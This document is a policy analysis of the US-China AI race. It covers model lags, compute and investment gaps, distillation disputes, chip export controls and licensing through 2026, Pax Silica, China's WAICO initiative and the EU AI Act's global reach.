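Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Most questions that people put to chatbots are easy for any leading model, so voters often judge style as much as ability. A cyber task that takes hours gives a weaker model many more chances to fail. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, a difference that people chatting with them might never notice. If the task has 50 steps and every one has to go right, the first model will finish it about 61 per cent of the time and the second only about 36 per cent.

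When developers can see a test in advance, they can train a model on similar questions, deliberately or not, which raises its score by more than its general ability. CAISI includes some unpublished tests, which makes its results harder to inflate. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is a reason for some suspicion, but Epoch, which is independent of the government, found a similar lag.

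Estimates of China's lag also depend on which models are tested, and people often confuse the lag of open-weight models with the lag of China. DeepSeek's models feature heavily in public evaluations because testers can download them and run them as they like. But some of China's best models are closed, including some of Alibaba's strongest Qwen models and the models behind ByteDance's Doubao, a chatbot with more than 100 million daily users. American companies also release open-weight models. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models from any country lagged the frontier by about three months on average, less than half its later figure for China. AISI's range on cyber tasks mostly reflects models whose weights are public, so it would overstate China's lag if a closed Chinese model did better.

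These measurements cover only models that companies have released. American and Chinese companies might each use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so the true gap between the two countries' laboratories could be larger or smaller than any figure in the table.

In early 2026, China's best public models were, by the best estimate, four to eight months behind on difficult work and closer in ordinary conversation. If AI research speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in ability.

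*Red Lines*, a report by Daniel Remler, argues that Washington should assess the absolute risks of Chinese models instead of thinking in terms of a race, according to CNAS's summary. A Chinese model that could help someone attack a power station would be dangerous even if an American model could do the same eight months earlier.

### Computing power and capital

The gap in computing power is far larger than the gap in models. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He was most worried about research, because OpenAI and others could put huge amounts of computing power into the next generation of models. China Electronics News also acknowledges that China does not have enough computing power and is still catching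 up in some technologies.

Chinese models have taken about seven months to match the leader's, which is surprisingly fast if better algorithms were all that helped them catch up. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match the leader's current model through better algorithms alone. With a hundredth, it would need more than four years.

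There are several possible reasons. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and test ideas, so their advantage in any one training run may be much smaller than tenfold. Followers can skip experiments that the leader has already shown don't work. Chinese engineers have also become very good at getting more from each chip. Lin's figure is also a rough estimate, and Lin, an engineer who wants more chips, has little reason to understate the shortage.

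China is short of chips more than electricity. The Cipher Brief says that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make competitive AI chips in large numbers, China could probably power them more easily than the United States could.

The gap in spending is also very wide. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion after the companies' first-quarter results. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or around $18 billion a year. That is roughly a ninth of the average for the four American companies, based on the lower figure.

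Stanford's AI Index found an even larger gap in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. These figures overstate the gap because the Chinese state also puts public money into technology through investment funds. But even if public money tripled the Chinese total, the United States would have invested more than seven times as much.

JPMorganChase describes these patterns as two different bets, with the United States concentrating on the frontier and China on deployment at scale. It's hard to know how much of China's bet is a free choice. Chan attributes it partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to limited computing power and capital. Companies that cannot afford the largest training runs have a strong reason to focus on efficiency. American Affairs warns Americans not to assume that China has settled for second best, and argues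 that its leaders have a different understanding of what the competition is about. If China's approach is a response to scarcity, plentiful chips would lead its companies to start much larger training runs. If it is a real preference, more of the new chips would go to running AI in factories and government offices.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Companies often use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to make their own small, cheap models behave more like large ones.

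A developer writes a large set of questions, collects the answers of the stronger model, known as the teacher, and then trains the weaker model, the student, to produce similar answers. This works especially well if the teacher's answers include its reasoning. The student learns much more from a full solution to a maths problem, which shows how to break the problem down and check each step, than from the correct final answer alone.

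A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the words that the model outputs, so the customer's student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

In January 2025 DeepSeek openly distilled its R1 reasoning model, using about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These models became much better at mathematics without going through R1's expensive training.

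The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Those numbers came from Anthropic's own records, and the company has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with all three and supports tighter controls on chips. But federal agencies made similar accusations under their own names in September.

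Even if Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges is right, those exchanges provide only a small part of what a developer needs to build a frontier model. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, over 900 times as many. A model still has to learn language and general knowledge from an enormous body of text before it can benefit from another model's answers. Distillation helps most in the later stages of training, when a fairly small number of excellent examples can greatly improve how a model reasons or uses tools.

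This makes it hard to tell how much of China's closeness depends on access to American models. If it depends heavily on them, Chinese developers can follow quickly but will struggle to overtake, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little beyond what the other model can already do. The gap would also widen if American companies cut off their access. But a model can surpass the one it learned from through further training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek reported large gains from this kind of training when it built R1. Chinese models are therefore more than copies, and they could keep improving even if distillation were blocked.

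### One race or five?

If China is betting on adoption, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, argues that the two countries are in at least five races. They are competing to innovate, which includes the sprint to AGI, to integrate AI into national security organisations, to integrate it into the economy, and to build the AI technology that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid.

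Kahl and Mitre think China has particular strengths in adopting and exporting AI. Its civilian technology companies have closer ties to the military, while American agencies buy technology slowly and do not get early access to the newest models. China is also ahead in industrial robots and is building "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers. Its population is ageing, so its government has a reason to welcome automation that might cause a political crisis in the United States. Abroad, it offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to countries that American investors tend to neglect.

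Their argument depends on the American lead in innovation being too short to decide the other races. They point out that the best Chinese models are only months behind and that frontier models are becoming easier to obtain, so the advantage should go to whoever uses them best. Anyone who expects steady progress in AI should find this persuasive. A factory with three years of experience using AI will probably get more from an older model than a factory that has just started will get from the newest one.

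Those who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that a sudden advance in capability would outweigh the other four races. Five years of work on integrating AI into the army may matter little if a rival's AI can do a decade of weapons research in a year. Computing power would also matter more once AI did the research, so the difference Lin described, which has so far put China only months behind, might then put it years behind.

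AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that one country will break away. It says this could happen only with a breakthrough that the country could defend, and that even many optimistic researchers are increasingly sceptical of a sudden takeoff. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by Kritik Bakış, argues that American strategy should depend on how hard it is to catch up. The United States should concentrate on spreading its systems abroad if catching up is easy, and on protecting the foundations of its lead if it is hard.

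The other races would matter even in a sudden takeoff, because new weapons have to be manufactured and China leads in industrial robots. A government that doesn't know whether to expect a sudden takeoff therefore has good reason to prepare for either outcome, and CNAS advises the United States to balance its near-term and long-term bets on AI. China's Five-Year Plan can be read as a similar hedge, with most of the effort going into AI that is useful now and a little into finding out whether AGI is within reach.

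## What has the United States done to win?

An American official who believes the first-to-AGI claim should refuse to let Alibaba buy Nvidia's chips, but one who believes the largest-ecosystem claim should approve the sale, because Alibaba's programmers would otherwise switch from CUDA to Huawei's software.

The claims conflict over China itself and over countries such as Malaysia, where a data centre can be both an American export success and the best computer a Chinese laboratory can use. In most of the world they do not conflict. Selling chips to Japan, for example, enlarges the American ecosystem and does little for China. Since 2022 Washington has tried both denying chips and selling them, sometimes in the same week.

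### How the chip controls work

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The controls also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips to restrict from export mainly by a measure now called total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because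 developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

Nvidia kept its chips just as fast and slowed down the connection.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Connection (GB per second) | Could Chinese companies buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Not after October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
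| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Until April 2025, then with a licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | With a licence, from January 2026 |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. V3 is better evidence that the first version of the controls had a badly chosen limit than that the controls failed, though people often cite it as proof of failure.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and set limits on total performance and on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to score just under the 2,400 limit for a chip of its density. The H20 was poor for training, but it had more and faster memory than the H100. That made it good at running models, because a chip must read a model's weights from memory for every token it produces. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the kind that manufacturers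 stack beside an AI chip.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. By July the administration had reversed its position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that it wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

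Lutnick was applying the largest-ecosystem claim to China. But a plan to make another country dependent works badly once that country's government knows about it. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, but it was still two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump never allowed sales of Blackwell, the generation in between.

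A BIS rule of January 2026 set the terms, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). BIS would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which let it take a share even though the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

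Few of the chips reached China. About ten companies had permission by May 2026 but had received none, and in July Kessler told Congress that very few had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping them.

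Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee took the unusual step of publishing the licensing records, which it announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

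The policy therefore satisfied neither claim. The United States issued licences for 879,000 chips, enough to alarm anyone who thinks computing power will decide who reaches AGI first, but far too few chips arrived to keep a country's programmers dependent on Nvidia.

### Have the controls slowed China or helped Huawei?

Nobody can observe the AI industry that China would have had without the controls, so the evidence about their effects is indirect.

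Some of the best evidence that the export controls hurt Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not money, and Alibaba's Lin Junyang has made a similar complaint. Their companies have also worked hard to use American chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips, and they would have had little reason to do either if Huawei's were as good.

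The same evidence shows that the controls leaked badly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China got 24 per cent of its AI computing power by renting it abroad and another 22 per cent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. That may be one reason Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier.

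The main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei a large home market that Nvidia cannot enter. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument that supporters of the controls have to answer, because Huawei can use that market to grow and refine its chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has lobbied hard for sales to China, said in October 2025 that his company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

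Supporters of the controls have two good replies. The first is that Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips, through a national investment fund set up in 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan a year later, so it would have backed Huawei anyway. The second is that the limits on chip-making tools hold Huawei back directly. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had an interest in showing that the controls worked.

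The chips in Hong Kong weaken Huang's case further. If Beijing keeps out H200s that Washington has approved, Huawei has a protected market whatever Washington does. But the controls probably caused part of Beijing's reluctance, since a country that has lost its supplier once will not want to depend on it again. Selling freely now might not restore the dependence of 2021.

The export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI in the short term and strengthened the Chinese chip industry in the long term. Whether that is a good trade depends on when AGI arrives and how much it matters to build it first. If AGI is three years away and an intelligence explosion follows, a delay of several months could be worth losing the whole Chinese market. If it is 15 years away, China may have excellent chips of its own by then, and the United States will have given up customers for a temporary lead.

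The controls also have a cost at home. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value when Washington restricted sales to their Chinese customers.

### Selling the American stack

A week before leaving office in January 2025, President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to set how many advanced chips each country could buy. It put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The third group, which included most countries, had a default limit of about 50,000 chips per country through 2027, although approved companies could exceed it. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

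The rule suited the goal of reaching AGI first because it made it hard for China to get computing power through a third country. But it was a poor way to build the largest ecosystem, since it gave countries in the middle group, including India, Poland and Switzerland, a new reason to look for another supplier.

In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but no replacement came for 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

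On 23 July 2025, the day the *AI Action Plan* was published, Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government picks the best proposals and supports them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The program puts into practice the claim that the largest ecosystem sets the standard, because a ministry that buys all the layers together will find it harder to replace any one of them.

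The order supplied no new money, and the programme began slowly. When the 90-day deadline arrived in October 2025, the Commerce Department asked industry for comments on how the programme should work. Some of the largest sales came through ordinary export licences instead. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

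Selling a package also takes a lot of coordination. A government that wants a cheap chatbot for its schools can download a Chinese model right away, without waiting for an American consortium to put together a package that includes a data centre.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership of friendly countries, in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things that AI needs. Jacob Helberg, who had supported a Manhattan Project for AGI as a member of the USCC, runs it from the State Department. On 15 November 2026 he brought partners together to sign the San Francisco Declaration. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the other signatories were Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

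The signatories declare that economic security is fundamental to national security and that protecting sensitive technologies is a shared endeavour. The five working groups proposed so far would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security and resilience. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* places the pact in the context of growing competition with China.

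Pax Silica is meant to serve both claims, since partners are supposed to buy from one another and keep China out. Its weakness is that their supply chains depend on non-signatories. Neither Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, nor the Netherlands, where ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, signed the declaration.

Partners may also find it hard to persuade their own citizens. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli call the partnership an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain.

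### The November 2026 rule

The day after the signing, Washington put new restrictions on some of the countries that had signed. On 16 November BIS filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting in third countries the chips they could not buy. Trump left for Asia the same day, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

The core of the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), applies worldwide. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means a total performance score above 12 million, in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 chips. DeepSeek used nearly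 three times as many to train V3. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes into China, but exempts American-owned data centres there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, and that a related part of the rule may immediately disrupt chip designers based in Israel. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had all just signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

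The effects were quick. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia's distributors told customers they would not supply anyone who rents any amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and the restrictions may delay Zhipu's next model by several months.

ChinaTalk has estimated the longer-term effect using its own model of Chinese computing power. In that model, rented clusters make up about a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Every 10 per cent of the rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's total by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A six-month gain, the figure in ChinaTalk's title, would therefore require the rule to stop more than half of the rented computing power. ChinaTalk says its numbers are illustrative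 and measure computing power, not model quality, which would fall behind by less.

The 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for China amount to roughly three quarters of that rented pool, so one part of the government had offered to sell China most of the computing power that another part was trying to cut off. By November the disagreement was public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that is under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips and says it complies with the law. Asked about the split, Trump said that one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and that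 both views were acceptable. He also suggested that Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with Beijing, according to the Associated Press account in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

The rule's effect depends on enforcement. It exempts computing power that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok, and BIS will have to check that nobody is also using those chips to train a chatbot. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Virginia. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

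Congress wants to make it harder to reverse the policy of denying chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November amid a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and that the company reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. On 1 December he conceded to congressional investigators that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold chips for that purpose.

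Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence act. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making tools. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by passing a joint resolution. A president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president was determined to make.

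### Fewer rules at home

The administration has also used the race to argue against regulating American companies. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed agencies to identify all actions they had taken under Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked three days earlier, and to suspend or rescind any that hindered that policy. It also commissioned the *AI Action Plan*.

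Much of the remaining regulation comes from the states, and removing it has been harder. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

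The best argument for a single national rule is that a small company cannot easily follow fifty different ones. But this is a reason to have one good law, and it would hold even if the United States were not racing China. The race adds only the claim that the United States cannot risk delay, and it is not obvious that state laws cause much. They apply to Chinese companies that sell in California as well as to American ones, and China's own developers have stayed close to the frontier while meeting stricter rules on what their models may say. Some regulation might even help the United States build the largest ecosystem, because a foreign hospital may prefer a product that someone has checked.

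Support for overriding the states seems to be weakening. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the act would set a federal minimum for the safety of powerful models and generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

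### A programme for AGI itself

No public federal programme aims to build AGI. The closest in style is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025 through an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train models for science and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The goal is faster discovery in fields such as fusion and materials, which the department could achieve without AGI.

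The Pentagon has focused more on preparing for AGI than on building it. The defence act for 2026 required it to set up a committee to study how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop and how the armed forces should adopt and govern it. Building AGI is still left to private companies, and the government helps them by restricting their Chinese competitors, promoting their exports and opposing many of the rules that would bind them.

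## How do China and other countries try to shape the rules?

China and the European Union both have a say in the rules for AI without having the best models. China has found 38 founding members for a new AI organisation while its models trail America's by months, and the European Union regulates American developers although none of its own match them. The first-to-AGI argument assumes that the winner can turn its power into standards that other countries have to accept, but these cases suggest that rules don't follow capability that closely. Many other governments care more about not having to obey other countries' rules than about writing rules for the world.

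### An organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan, Premier Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan makes 13 non-binding proposals on subjects such as data, energy use, safety and help for developing countries. The Wire China notes that it also called for global technical standards.

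China wants most of the work of setting international AI rules to go through the United Nations. Developing countries hold a majority there, and a government's vote counts the same whether or not its country has a frontier model. China also has less to lose by avoiding Western-led groups, since the international network of AI safety institutes did not include Chinese institutions.

On the same day, according to CGTN (2026), China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin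 Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India stayed out.

WAICO was still being set up in November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on the 6th, and three days later China's Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to do so and would keep working to get the organisation running. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the agreement's effective date, but Russia's decree accepting it took effect that day, so the site may have confused the two.

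RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these involves policing companies. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement creates only a decision-making council and a secretariat. The council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members. It decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting.

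If all 38 founding members ratify and each has one vote, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. China could not dictate the result, but it would not need every member to agree.

### What Xi offered, and what Beijing gains

The day after the signing, Xi Jinping opened the 2026 World AI Conference and set out four principles. *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance*, from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, summarises them as open collaboration, safety under human oversight, respect for cultural diversity, and governance through the UN. It notes that much of this already appears in the AI principles of the OECD, UNESCO and the G7. Xi was sharper about access, saying that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". He also warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which listeners took as a criticism of American export controls.

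He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and centres for applying AI that China would set up with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. Split evenly among about 130 developing countries, the places would come to roughly eight per country a year. That is far too few to train a country's programmers, but it could reach most of the officials who write a small country's AI policy.

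Critics think this is how Beijing will benefit. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. Officials who learn on Chinese systems may buy them, and their engineers may then find it easiest to adopt Chinese specifications. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks whether the result will be real pluralism or standards led by China. The 38 member countries could also act together in other bodies, such as the ITU, where they make up about a fifth of the membership.

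Other critics worry that WAICO neglects human rights. Expansión's *WAICO* (2026) argues that institutions built around state sovereignty leave outsiders less room to object when a government abuses its own citizens. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, found that official statements about WAICO referred to safe use but did not otherwise discuss human rights. It also attributes Serbia's membership partly to Chinese investment there.

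KBC reports that many of the governments that joined WAICO feel they had little influence over the rules rich countries have already written, which may help explain why they joined. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table". WAICO's stated functions don't require members to stop buying from Nvidia or OpenAI, so joining commits them to little, and a long membership list is weak evidence of influence. A researcher at CEIAS, a Central European think tank, calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance more aspiration than impact so far, and a colleague notes that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will fund it.

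### An open-source community for BRICS

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, Xi also said China would pioneer an open-source AI community for the group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and other large emerging economies. According to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics*, the members would cooperate on developing and applying large language models, and China would run seminars and training courses. Xi separately proposed a shared cloud platform.

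The open-source AI community and cloud platform that China proposed for BRICS do not exist yet. The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* reports that the summit documents do not settle which models the community would use, where the cloud platform would be, how it would handle data or which countries would take part. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and could raise the proposals again.

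The summit's joint declaration left out the open-source community that Xi proposed. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes this as a sign that members including India and the United Arab Emirates have not fully embraced China's vision. That may be right, but the article also reports that the declaration came out on Saturday, before Xi made his proposal on Sunday. The members may have declined to include the community, or China may not have pressed them to.

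Anyone can already download Qwen or DeepSeek without joining a community, but BRICS could add a group of governments that build public services on the same models and share the tools, which would make it harder for members to switch. Xi also said China would help BRICS countries build smart factories and develop standards and norms for them. This part of his offer has received less notice but may matter more for standards, because a factory keeps its machines for decades, and specifications that arrive with the machines are much harder to replace than a chatbot.

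China's offer also depends on its companies continuing to publish their best models. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Beijing was considering restrictions on its own models. A government can keep any model it has already downloaded, whatever Beijing decides, but it may not get newer ones.

### Europe's market and the Brussels effect

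Europe shapes the rules by setting conditions for selling to its customers. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

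Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. According to ETV Bharat, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to request evaluations of general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover.

Rules like these can spread beyond Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, and Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the Act was still a proposal. They write that companies may follow European rules everywhere because this is cheaper than making two versions of a product (the *de facto* effect), and that other governments may copy the rules into their own laws (the *de jure* effect).

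Suppose an American company sells software that screens job applicants, and the software follows European rules. A looser version for customers outside Europe would earn an extra $2 million a year but cost $3 million a year to maintain, so the company will sell the European version everywhere. If the looser version earned an extra $10 million, the company would keep both. The choice depends on how big the European market is and how easily the company can split its product, not on where the world's best model comes from.

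Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act, and that the *de facto* effect was especially likely for high-risk systems from large American technology companies. Rules about how a company builds a model should also spread more easily than rules about what it shows to users, because training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, while adding a label for European users costs little.

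The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes safety commitments. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published their own safety frameworks, so it's hard to say how much the EU changed their practices. Meta refused to sign. It had also withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024, which shows that a company can respond to strict rules by keeping products out of the market.

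Other governments have copied the structure of the EU's AI Act more readily than its penalties. South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, sets special requirements for "high-impact" AI, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, a negligible amount for a large company.

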